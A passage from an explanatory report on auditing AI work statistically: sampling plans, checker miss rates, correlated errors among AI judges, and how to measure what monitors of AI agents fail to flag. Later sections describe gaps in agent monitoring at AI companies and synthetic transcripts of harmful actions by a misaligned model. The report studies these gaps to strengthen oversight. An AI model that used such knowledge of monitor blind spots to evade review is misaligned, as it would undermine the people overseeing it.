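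The more important finding for auditors is that the errors made the programme's diversity score 65% too high. The programme scores diversity as an effective number of species, which rises when there are more species or when their numbers are more even. The submitted labels gave a score of 8.16, and the experts' corrections reduced it to 4.94. An error rate alone would not have revealed this, because mistaking cattle for a lion can add a rare species to the record, while confusing two common species may change almost nothing. To estimate the score to within 5%, ATLAS needed a median of 1,625 checks, compared with 2,550 when it drew records uniformly.

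Lin and colleagues also tried a Bayesian version that needed fewer checks, only 250 for the score, but doesn't guarantee that its intervals remain reliable when an auditor looks at them repeatedly. The final interval contained the true score in 96 of 100 simulated audits, but all the intervals along the way contained it in only 71. This version worked well for an auditor who stopped when the interval was narrow enough, but one who stopped when the score looked suspicious could easily have been misled.

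These audits replayed records that experts had already corrected, and they took the experts' labels as true. They also estimated error rates, which takes more checks than accepting or rejecting a lot. Wald's test needs only about 85 checks on a good lot to choose between error rates of 1% and 5%.

### Letting the auditor choose where to look

People who test AI systems often do something less orderly than any of this. They try a few cases, notice a weakness, try more cases like it, and stop after 10 to 50. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, from May 2026, gives statistical rules for such audits. They don't estimate an average error rate, which is impossible when the auditor picks the cases to find trouble. They test two competing claims instead:

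- The system performs adequately in every group of cases above a minimum size, such as 5% of all inputs.
- The auditor's way of searching will lead to a group in which it does not.

The auditor tests each claim with a separate betting game. Before each check, the auditor chooses a group that looks weak and bets that the system will do badly there. Because the auditor bets before seeing the result, each bet can use everything learned so far without invalidating the test. The system fails the audit if the money in the game against the first claim reaches 20 times the stake, and passes if the second claim is rejected.

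In simulations on science questions, an auditor who knew the weak group in advance could prove the fault with 15 to 25 answers. An automated auditor that had to find the group itself needed more answers, but did much better than fixed sampling schemes. In the audit of clinical notes described earlier, the automated auditor learned to concentrate on the least accurate categories without knowing which category each case belonged to.

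Passing a system takes longer than failing one. The auditor has to set a limit on the number of checks for finding a fault, and the paper proves that no valid test can do better than chance at passing a system before the auditor reaches that limit. A pass may also reflect the auditor's search method more than the system's quality. In the simulations, auditors with weak search methods frequently passed systems that had a faulty group. A pass can show that there are no faulty groups only if the search would eventually find any that existed.

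An organisation could use this kind of audit to look for types of agent action that its monitor tends to miss, but not to estimate how many harmful actions the monitor misses overall.

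## Mistakes made by the checker

Every plan so far has assumed a checker who recognises every error and never marks a correct item as wrong. *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025) notes that the international sampling standards traditionally assume the same. But by the court's standard, the reviewers at the Board of Veterans' Appeals missed at least five in six cases of defective reasoning. If a checker missed five in six errors, the (132, 3) plan would pass a lot with 5% errors 97% of the time, compared with 10% for a perfect checker.

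### The error rate a checker records

A checker can pass an item that is wrong or condemn one that is right. The *miss rate*, m, is the share of wrong items that the checker passes. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of correct items that the checker marks as wrong. If the true error rate is p, the checker records errors at the rate

p′ = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

The first term counts the errors the checker catches, and the second counts the correct items the checker wrongly marks as errors. To find the chance that a large lot passes, the auditor replaces p with p′ in the binomial formula. For the (132, 3) plan, this gives the following chances.

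| True error rate | Faultless checker | Checker who misses half of all errors | Checker who misses 30% and has 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 1% | 96% | over 99% | 53% |
| 2% | 73% | 96% | 35% |
| 3% | 44% | 86% | 22% |
| 5% | 10% | 58% | 7% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | 10% | 0.2% |

A checker who misses half of all errors halves a lot's apparent error rate, on average. A lot with 5% errors then passes 58% of the time, and the plan gives the protection the auditor wanted at 5% only when the true error rate reaches 10%.

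False alarms mainly affect the low-error end of the curve, where they cause good lots to fail. With the checker in the last column, a lot with 1% errors passes only 53% of the time, and a lot with no errors fails 27% of the time. When nearly all the items are correct, a small false-alarm rate produces more recorded errors than the real errors do. In a sample of 132 from a lot with 1% errors, this checker records 3.5 errors on average, and 2.6 of them are false.

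Plans that allow no errors are especially sensitive to the checker's mistakes. Under the plan (45, 0), a lot with 0.1% errors passes 96% of the time if the checker makes no mistakes, but 61% of the time if the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both 1%. Chattinnawat (2013), in *Investigating design of zero acceptance number single sampling plans with inspection errors*, found an extreme drop in the chance of passing at this level of inspection error. The exact calculation for a finite lot gives a lower chance of passing than the binomial approximation.

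The remedy for false alarms that takes the least work is to have a second expert confirm every error the checker records, usually three or four items in a good lot. If the expert removes all the false alarms, a lot with 1% errors passes 99% of the time. But a lot with 5% errors now passes 32% of the time instead of 7%, because false alarms no longer offset the errors the checker misses. The auditor can restore both protections by raising the sample from 132 to 190 and leaving the acceptance number at 3. Dividing 132 by the share of errors the checker catches, 0.7, gives almost the same sample size. For a checker who misses half the errors, the plan becomes (266, 3). Without the second expert, the auditor would need more than 400 checks per lot to handle a 30% miss rate and a 2% false alarm rate.

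### Measuring the checker with seeded items

These adjustments require the auditor to know m and f. Auditors usually measure them with *seeded items*, items with known answers that they place among the ordinary ones. Suppose a checker passes 30 of 100 seeded errors and condemns 20 of 1,000 items known to be correct. The estimated miss rate is then 30% and the false-alarm rate 2%.

The auditor can then solve the formula for the true error rate:

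p = (p′ − f) / (1 − m − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. If the checker just described records errors in 3.5% of labels, the corrected rate is 0.015/0.68, or 2.2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator for language models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a method for choosing how many of the known-answer items should be right and how many wrong to make the interval as short as possible.

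That figure is very uncertain. Twenty false alarms in 1,000 are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 1.2% to 3.1%, and over that range the corrected rate falls from 3.3% to 0.6%. Having an expert confirm the recorded errors also helps here, because it leaves only the miss rate to correct for. If 1.5% of all labels are confirmed errors, the estimate is 1.5% divided by 0.7, or 2.1%. With 100 seeded errors, the miss rate could be anywhere from 21% to 40%, but the estimate ranges only from 1.9% to 2.5%.

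The correction fails for a checker that barely distinguishes right from wrong, because 1 − m − f is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable and the interval can widen sharply. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge that screened the conversations of transaction agents caught about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, and in one case it reported no defects. The paper concludes that a reported rate of zero cannot limit the true rate without independent human data. A judge may catch most defects of one kind and none of another, so a reported zero is compatible with any number of the second kind. The conclusion would be too strong if the judge caught a fifth of every kind of defect, since no flags in 1,000 conversations would then put the true rate below about 1.5%.

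The correction also assumes that the checker does as well on ordinary items as on seeded ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI classifier to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. In a test, the classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the paper applied those rates to 65,704 pairs. Some of these were pairs of human comments, which the test did not include. The paper describes it as plausible but untested that the rates hold for them too. An auditor makes the same assumption when using seeded errors from one contractor's work to measure a checker who inspects another's.

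Seeded errors can be too easy to find. Errors that the auditor invents may be cruder than real ones, and errors taken from past work are limited to those somebody found. A checker who recognises seeded items may also check them more carefully.

Repeat checks can estimate a checker's miss rate without using invented errors. Suppose two checkers separately inspect the same 2,000 labels, and each finds 40 errors, 32 of them the same. The first checker caught 32 of the 40 errors that the second found, which suggests a miss rate of 20%. The estimated total is 40 × 40 / 32, or 50 errors, of which the two together have found 48. This estimate assumes that the checkers miss errors independently. If the labels contain another 30 errors that neither checker can recognise, the true total is 80 and each checker has missed half of them, but their verdicts are the same as before.

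### Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

A person's miss rate depends on how common errors are. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect* and have documented it among radiologists and airport baggage screeners. When what they are looking for is rare, people more often say it is absent.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects data labelling. It first reanalyses an experiment in which university students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. The students knew the share of blasts in each block of images. When 10% of the images showed blasts, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. As blasts became more common, the students missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms.

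Taking a majority vote of seven students made misses more frequent at 10% prevalence and false alarms more frequent at 90%. At every other prevalence, the vote reduced both kinds of mistake. Voting helps only when the typical voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If each person recognises a blast with probability q, a majority of three does so with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which is smaller than q whenever q is below one half.

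Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. One in three images was seeded. Users learned the right answer after labelling each seeded image, and only these images counted towards the prizes. Blasts made up 20% of the unseeded images in every group, but their share of the seeded images was 20% for some users and 50% for others.

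With 20%, individual users missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. With 50%, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two kinds of mistake were much closer to balanced. For an auditor, the important result is that the seeded images changed how people judged the unseeded ones.

The experiment does not show why, because users in the balanced group both saw more blasts overall (30% instead of 20%) and had less to gain from habitually answering "no", which was right for 50% of their seeded images instead of 80%. An auditor who wants the benefit can copy the whole arrangement, including the rewards.

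The researchers also tried correcting the answers afterwards. Some users gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and software averaged nine people's answers for each image. The averages were systematically too low. In one example, about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. The software then raised the averages, using the seeded images as a guide. When 20% of the seeded images were blasts, this reduced the miss rate to about 9%, compared with 28% for nine yes-or-no votes, and the false alarm rate was about 3%. Correcting each person's answers separately, without adjusting the average, raised the individual miss rate to nearly 60%.

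When 1% to 5% of labels are wrong, errors are even rarer than the targets in the task the students did poorly on. In a sample of 132 labels with 2% errors, the checker will see two or three errors. If the auditor mixes in 33 seeded errors, about a fifth of the items are wrong, and the checker has a quarter more items to check. The auditor leaves the seeded items out of the count. Seeding will probably lead the checker to raise more false alarms, which is another reason to have a second expert confirm the recorded errors. The auditor can also use the seeded errors to measure the checker's miss rate during the actual audit. A separate test in which half the items are wrong would probably understate that rate.

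### What AI checkers miss

An AI checker's effort can depend on the information it has about the worker, even though it doesn't get bored. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs drafted by Claude Haiku 5.5. Each brief gave nine figures from three companies' filings, and the reviewer could look up any of them. The reviewer was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each wrong figure that reached the client as 10 hours lost.

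In the main comparison, 12 of 40 draft briefs contained a planted error. When the instructions gave the true error rate, 30%, the reviewer checked every time and no wrong figure got through. When the instructions gave it as 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs. Nine of the 12 wrong figures reached the client, a miss rate of 75%, which left errors in 22.5% of the briefs.

Under the reviewer's instructions, skipping the full check was the right decision for a 3% error rate, but that rate was wrong. A full check took 27 minutes, and at 3% the expected loss from skipping it was only 18 minutes. Across the experiment's three versions of these instructions, the reviewer corrected the error in all 20 cases where it looked up a line that exposed one. Warning the reviewer to treat the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% as unverified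 and then checked nothing, and wrong figures still got through in 17.5% of briefs.

The experiment covers one model with explicit costs and planted errors, but it bears directly on audits that use a worker's record. The switching rules already reduce the sample for a worker with a good record. If the checker's instructions also mention that record, the checker may examine each sampled item less carefully. It is safer to leave the record out of the instructions and specify which lookups the checker must make.

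Even a diligent checker misses some errors. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* and had 11 AI systems or settings review them. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Newer models have since replaced several of these and may well do better. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures.

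Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied omissions directly in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes like those AI "scribes" write from recordings of consultations. The notes in each pair differed in a single fact, and AI judges with access to the transcript scored each note. When the flawed note contained an added or altered fact, the eight judge designs gave it the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs. When it was missing a fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Rewording the instructions, taking votes and optimising the prompt automatically did not make the judges detect omissions well enough to be usable.

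Turning the search for omissions into concrete questions did help. The judge listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each one was in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another caught 36.9% and falsely flagged 6.2%.

Even the better of these would be a poor basis for accepting lots, because it would flag 6.2% of the notes in a flawless lot and 9.3% in a lot where one note in ten lacked an important fact. Human reviewers do not seem to share this weakness, since Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. If a missing warning or document would make a decision wrong, a person should check for it, or the guidelines should list what must be present so that the AI checker can look for each item.

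### Errors that the checker and the worker share

In an audit, the important measure of an AI checker is how often it passes the kinds of errors made by the worker being audited. Organisations often choose a checker by its average accuracy, which is the wrong figure for this purpose because most of it comes from items the worker got right, where there was no error to miss.

Suppose a worker labels 1,000 requests as "safe" or "harmful" and gets 50 wrong. Because there are only two labels, a checker who also gets one of those 50 wrong will agree with the worker and pass the wrong label. The table compares three checkers. In the last row, a second expert removes the false alarms before the auditor applies the (132, 3) plan.

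| | Unlike the worker | Similar to the worker | Similar, but more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 1,000 labels | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| Correct labels condemned, of 950 | 95 | 20 | 5 |
| Worker's errors passed, of 50 | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| Miss rate on the worker's errors | 10% | 60% | 50% |
| Recorded errors to confirm, per sample of 132 | 18 | 5 | 4 |
| Chance that the lot passes | 15% | 73% | 58% |

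The least accurate checker gives by far the best protection against this worker, but also raises more false alarms for the expert to sort out.

How much two models' errors overlap depends on their error rates and on the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of items that both get wrong as

e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

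where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and r is the correlation. The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance. If a worker and a checker are each wrong 5% of the time and r is zero, the checker misses 5% of the worker's errors. If r is 0.3, the checker misses 34% of them.

Correlations of that size are normal among language models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of how often two models make the same mistakes, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. The paper found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's exam answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Among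 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, including models from different developers.

Later work suggests that using a checker from a different company helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models from five families judge the same true and false claims. They read the verdicts both from the models' answers and from *probes*, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so which two models are paired matters far more than which families they come from.

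These models were wrong on roughly a fifth of the claims, and at that rate chance accounts for about half of their shared errors. If a worker and a checker were each wrong 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, chance would account for only 15% of their shared errors. A less similar checker may therefore be more useful in audits of accurate workers than this experiment implies, if correlations stay as high when errors are rare. Either way, an auditor should test the intended pair on the worker's own errors instead of judging their similarity by who developed them. With the probes, a second model disagreed with the better model on only about 40% of the better model's mistakes.

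### When several checkers help

If checkers made mistakes independently, using a few checkers would remove most mistakes. Maisano and colleagues calculate OC curves for five inspectors who examine the same sample. When the majority decides each item, the curve stays close to that of a faultless inspector even if individual error rates are fairly high. The plan becomes far too strict if a single objection is enough to reject an item. Even in their most accurate set of five inspectors, with false-alarm rates from 1.2% to 6%, at least one inspector would object to a sound item 18% of the time. They assume that errors are independent, but acknowledge that this may not hold in practice.

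For AI judges it clearly does not hold. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

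k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Established ways of combining votes, such as weighting the judges by accuracy, recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

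Some of the answers counted as errors are defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, on which people also disagreed. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Model family made little difference here either, and in each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies.

Litvak seems to have found the opposite. Pooling all the systems' comments caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, 22 more than the best system alone, while running the same model three times added nothing. The two results are compatible because the findings were combined differently. A pool catches an error if any one system flags it, whereas a vote of nine requires five to flag it. Kohli's data show the same contrast, with at least one judge right on 95% of the items but the majority right on only 72%.

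Pooling therefore reduces misses, but somebody has to sort out the false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. The 11 reviews contained 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, many of them presumably duplicates or valid criticisms of the original papers. In an acceptance audit, five independent systems with 2% false alarms each would together object to nearly 10% of correct labels, and almost every good lot would fail the (132, 3) plan. If an expert confirmed each objection, they would check only about 14 of the 132 items in a sample from a lot with 1% errors. Pooling looks like a good remedy when it selects items for an expert and does not decide the verdict.

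Sending disagreements to people works in a similar way. In Kohli's data, the nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items. If people settled all of those correctly, the only errors left would be the 29 items that the judges unanimously got wrong, compared with 280 errors under majority voting. But people would have to review about two-thirds of the items.

Comparing the judges with each other will not find those 29. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are identical to those of accurate judges rating a better answer. Logical contradictions can reveal some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about claims and their opposites, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. Two models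 that accept both statements share an error, which can be counted without knowing the right answer. This method cannot detect models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

To estimate the share of a worker's real errors that an AI checker misses, an auditor has to have people examine items the checker passed. Suppose the checker inspects 4,000 labels, passes 3,880 and marks 120 as wrong. An expert examines all 120 and a random 500 of those that passed, in mixed order and without knowing the AI's verdicts. The expert confirms that 100 of the 120 are wrong and finds 13 errors among the 500. That suggests the checker missed about 101 errors among the 3,880 labels it passed, which is about half of the worker's errors.

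Errors make up only 2.6% of the 500 passed labels but 18% of the 620 items the expert sees, so the mixing should weaken the prevalence effect. The miss rate estimate is rough, since 13 errors in 500 are compatible with a rate anywhere from 35% to 63%. Four months of similar results would narrow the range to between 43% and 57%, provided that neither the worker nor the checker had changed.

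## Rare severe errors and the cases a monitor does not flag

If 2.6% of the labels that an AI checker passed are wrong, an expert who re-examines 500 of them will find about 13 errors. If one in 100,000 is wrong, the expert will almost certainly find none, so a clean sample of 500 reveals very little. Severe errors are often that rare, and the most worrying ones are among the actions that a monitor let through, which people seldom review.

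### How many clean checks rule out a rare error

When a single severe error is too many, the natural choice is a *zero-acceptance plan*, in which c = 0 and one error in the sample rejects the lot. If a share p of the items in a large lot is wrong, a sample of n contains no errors with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants this probability to be no larger than beta, the consumer's risk. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the sample size:

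n = ln(beta) / ln(1 − p)

With p at 5% and beta at 10%, this gives the 45 checks found earlier. Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p for small p, ruling out an error rate of p at 95% confidence takes about 3/p clean checks. This is the *rule of three*. Equivalently, after n clean checks, an auditor can rule out error rates above 3/n.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed at 95% confidence | Time at one minute each |
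|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 5,000 hours |

The checks in the last row would take 125 people a week. Accepting a consumer's risk of 10% instead of 5% would still leave about 230,000 checks.

These plans can also reject good work. If the true error rate is one in a million, a tenth of the rate in the last row, the sample of 299,572 will still contain at least one error 26% of the time, and the lot will fail. To pass 95% of the time, the worker would need an error rate of about one in 5.8 million.

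The formula assumes that the checker recognises every error. A checker who misses half of them must check twice as many cases, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are this rare.

### Why inspectors check every item for critical defects

Classical inspectors avoided the problem by checking every unit for critical defects. Military standard 105D allowed the buyer to require this and to reject the lot as soon as one turned up. Sampling is a poor way to find a single bad item. If one of 1,000 labels is critically wrong, a sample of n labels has an n/1,000 chance of including it, so a 95% chance takes 950 checks, and checking the remaining 50 adds little work.

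Deming's all-or-none rule leads to the same conclusion. If a check costs $2 and an escaped error costs $1 million, the break-even rate is one error in 500,000 actions, and the organisation should check everything if the error rate is higher. Showing that the rate is below break-even takes 1.5 million checks without an error. A week's unflagged stream contains only 995,000 actions, so the auditor would have to check more than the whole stream to show that full checking was unnecessary.

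People cannot inspect all 995,000 unflagged actions each week, but they can inspect every action in a narrow class. If only 2,000 of the week's million actions could delete customer records, people could approve each of them beforehand in a total of 33 hours. The monitor has to inspect all the rest, and people review a sample to measure how much it misses.

Recidiviz's *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* describes a gradual move from full human review to sampling. Recidiviz makes software for criminal justice agencies, including a tool that transcribes face-to-face meetings and extracts the important information. At first, people review every output within two business days, and users may record at most 20 meetings a week. In the third phase, the cap is 200 meetings and people review 10% of outputs, "including all flagged outputs". In the last phase, there is no cap, people review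 a statistical sample, and an automated check covers every output.

If flagged outputs count towards the 10% reviewed in the third phase, few reviews may be left for unflagged ones. For example, if 15 of a week's 200 meetings are flagged, only five reviews remain for the other 185. At five a week, it would take more than a year to collect the 299 clean checks needed to rule out a 1% error rate among unflagged meetings.

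### Why reviewing the flags can't reveal the misses

The same imbalance exists at AI companies that monitor their own agents. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes this monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, the only two companies GovAI knew to have published anything about it. The monitors read transcripts of what the agents have already done, and people examine whatever the monitors flag.

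Reviewing only the actions a monitor flags can't show how many harmful actions it misses, however careful the reviewers are. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any filter that selects some items for review and excludes the rest. For example, a monitor could flag the same actions in two different weeks, and reviewers could reach the same verdicts on them, even if every unflagged action was harmless in the first week and harmful in the second. The reviewers would have the same evidence both times, so no calculation from that evidence can set an upper limit on the misses lower than the total number of unflagged actions.

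In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did sample ordinary traffic, drawing about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations uniformly at random from eligible traffic across four releases. GPT-5 graders, rather than human reviewers, looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the real replies and in a new model's replies to the same conversations. The researchers treated 0.003% as the lowest rate at which they could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour. By the rule of three, finding none in 100,000 conversations would rule out that rate.

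Uniform sampling covers only eligible traffic. The ChatGPT samples excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and traffic from OpenAI's coding agent and from developers' own applications, so the results give no direct evidence about misbehaviour in these cases. Williams and colleagues also simulated about 120,000 runs of the coding agent by OpenAI's own staff, but only where they had the complete code.

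### What a random sample of the unflagged actions can show

Suppose the invented organisation's monitor missed 20 severe actions last week. People check a random sample of 3,000 of the 995,000 unflagged actions, which takes 50 hours. Each missed severe action has a 0.3% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample contains at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.997^20, or about 6%.

To find the sample size that gives a 95% chance, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use a version of the zero-acceptance formula for a finite collection. With N items, m of them misses, the sample needed is at most

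n = N × (1 − beta^(1/m))

With N = 995,000, m = 20 and beta = 0.05, this is about 138,000 actions, or 2,300 hours of checking.

A cleverer search can't reduce this by much without further assumptions. Suppose an auditor always passes a stream that has no misses. If 20 misses are then placed at random in that stream, the auditor will get the same results and pass it again unless they inspect one of the misses. An auditor who inspects T actions has at most a 20 × T/995,000 chance of doing so. To be wrong no more than 5% of the time, they must inspect at least 0.95 × 995,000/20 actions on average, or about 47,000. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that this limit holds even if the auditor chooses each action based on earlier results and also checks everything the monitor flagged.

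Less severe misses are more common, so the organisation can learn something about them from a sample of 3,000 unflagged actions. The usual measure is the monitor's *recall*, the share of all harmful actions that it flags. Suppose people check all 5,000 flags and find that 1,000 are correct, and the sample contains three misses.

1. The sample's elusion (its share of misses) is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.
2. Applied to all 995,000 unflagged actions, this gives about 995 misses.
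3. Estimated recall is 1,000/(1,000 + 995), or about 50%.

By this estimate, the monitor misses half of the harmful actions, even though elusion is only 0.1%. The estimate is very rough. At 95% confidence, three misses in 3,000 checks are consistent with about 205 to 2,900 misses in the whole stream, so recall could be between 26% and 83%. If ten times as many checks found ten times as many misses, that range would narrow to between 41% and 60%. The organisation could collect those checks over ten weeks, as long as the monitor and the agents didn't change.

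Even if none of the 3,000 sampled actions were a miss, there could still be about 990 misses in the stream, and the organisation could conclude only that recall was above 50%. To show that recall was at least 90%, reviewers would have to check about 26,000 actions and find no misses. None of these figures are specific to severe misses, because the 1,000 correct flags may be mostly for minor errors.

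Recall is much easier to establish when the filter's targets are common. In a worked example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for annotation. People check 500 of the selected sentences and find 100 relevant ones. They also check 300 of the excluded sentences and find none. From these 800 checks, they can conclude with 95% confidence that recall is at least 85%. This lower bound would have been 79% if they had found one relevant sentence in the excluded sample, and 75% if they had found two.

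These guarantees hold only if nobody uses the audit's results to change the monitor being certified. If engineers study the three misses and adjust the monitor to catch similar actions, the old sample is not a fair test of the new version, and the auditors need to draw a new sample.

An organisation that hasn't decided how sensitive the monitor should be can list several settings in advance and certify them together. In another of the paper's examples, three versions of a filter select 15%, 30% and 38% of a corpus, and 300 checks of the items each version excludes find no missed items. The guaranteed upper limits on missed items are 1.16%, 0.95% and 0.84% of the corpus. If the target is 1%, the organisation can choose the middle version and avoid the extra reviewing the third would require.

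### Checking suspicious actions more often

Most monitors give each action a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. The auditor can use the scores of unflagged actions to decide which ones to check. Suppose the auditor splits the 3,000 checks equally between the 15,000 unflagged actions with the highest scores and the other 980,000. The table shows the chance of finding at least one of the 20 severe misses.

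| Where the 20 severe misses are | Simple random sample of 3,000 | Half the checks on the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| 16 among the 15,000 highest scores | 6% | 82% |
| Spread evenly over all scores | 6% | 6% |
| None among the 15,000 highest scores | 6% | 3% |

Useful scores improve the search enormously, and useless ones do no harm to it. But the auditor can't simply count the misses found, because the sample contains far too many suspicious actions. The remedy is *inverse-probability weighting*, in which each miss counts as one divided by its chance of selection:

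estimated misses = sum of 1/πᵢ over the misses found

Here πᵢ is the chance that action i is sampled. An action with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten when it is sampled, so on average it counts once. In the example, a miss among the highest scores counts as 10 and a miss among the others counts as 653. Two high-scoring misses in the sample therefore give an estimate of 20, and one more miss with a low score raises it to 673.

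Every action must have some chance of being selected for audit. If the auditor never checks low-scoring actions, no weighting can account for the misses among them. The ATLAS method for auditing labels reserves a fixed share of its choices so that every label has some chance of selection.

Skewed sampling is much better for finding misses than for proving that there are few. If all 3,000 checks are clean, including 1,500 of low-scoring actions, there could still be nearly 2,000 misses among the 980,000 low-scoring actions, about twice as many as a clean simple random sample would allow. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate such guarantees by adding up a separate limit for each group. The result is valid even if the scores are worthless, but an auditor who wants a tighter limit has to assume that misses are rare among low scores. That assumption is risky because the scores come from the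 same monitor that misjudged the missed actions.

### Sampling in proportion to potential harm

Financial auditors use *monetary-unit sampling* to direct checks toward larger transactions without relying on suspicion. They sample individual dollars instead of transactions. An auditor might pick every 20,000th dollar in the accounts, from a random starting point, and check the transaction it belongs to. A $10,000 transaction then has a 50% chance of selection, a $10 transaction has a 0.05% chance, and any transaction of $20,000 or more is certain to be checked.

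An auditor of AI agents could sample actions in proportion to the most damage each could do. Suppose 5,000 of the 995,000 unflagged actions could each cause $10,000 of damage and the other 990,000 could each cause $10. The total exposure is about $60 million, and picking every 20,000th dollar gives about 3,000 checks. About 2,500 of these fall on the $10,000 actions, covering half of them. If the 20 severe misses are among those 5,000 actions, the sample is practically certain to include at least one. If the whole sample is clean, the rule of three limits the exposure from harmful actions to about $60,000, equivalent to six of the $10,000 actions.

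For the same 50 hours of work, this is far better than a simple random sample, but it limits the potential damage from missed actions rather than their number, so there could still be thousands of $10 misses. It also relies on the damage estimates. An action valued at $10 that could cost $1 million will almost never be checked. Accountants have the same problem with understated amounts, which are less likely to be sampled because they are recorded as small. An email that contains a password may look like any other email, so it is safer to base the estimate on what an agent's permissions allow it to do than on what it appears to be doing.

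### Planting severe cases

An auditor can test the monitor on severe cases created for the test instead of searching for rare misses. This takes far fewer checks because every case checked is severe. By the zero-acceptance formula, a monitor that flags all 59 of 59 planted cases has a recall of at least 95% on cases of that kind, at 95% confidence. If it flags 90 out of 100, its recall is probably between 82% and 95%.

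Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors with synthetic transcripts of harmful actions that a misaligned model might take. GovAI concludes that outsiders still can't judge how well the monitoring works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic transcripts, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of severe cases, 70% of those get past the filters, and human reviewers recognise 80% of the ones they receive. Reviewers would then recognise only about half of all severe cases. GovAI recommends that companies report how many planted cases reach human review, how many of those the reviewers escalate, and how long it takes to detect an attack.

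OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases, since the monitor and the employees may miss the same subtle ones.

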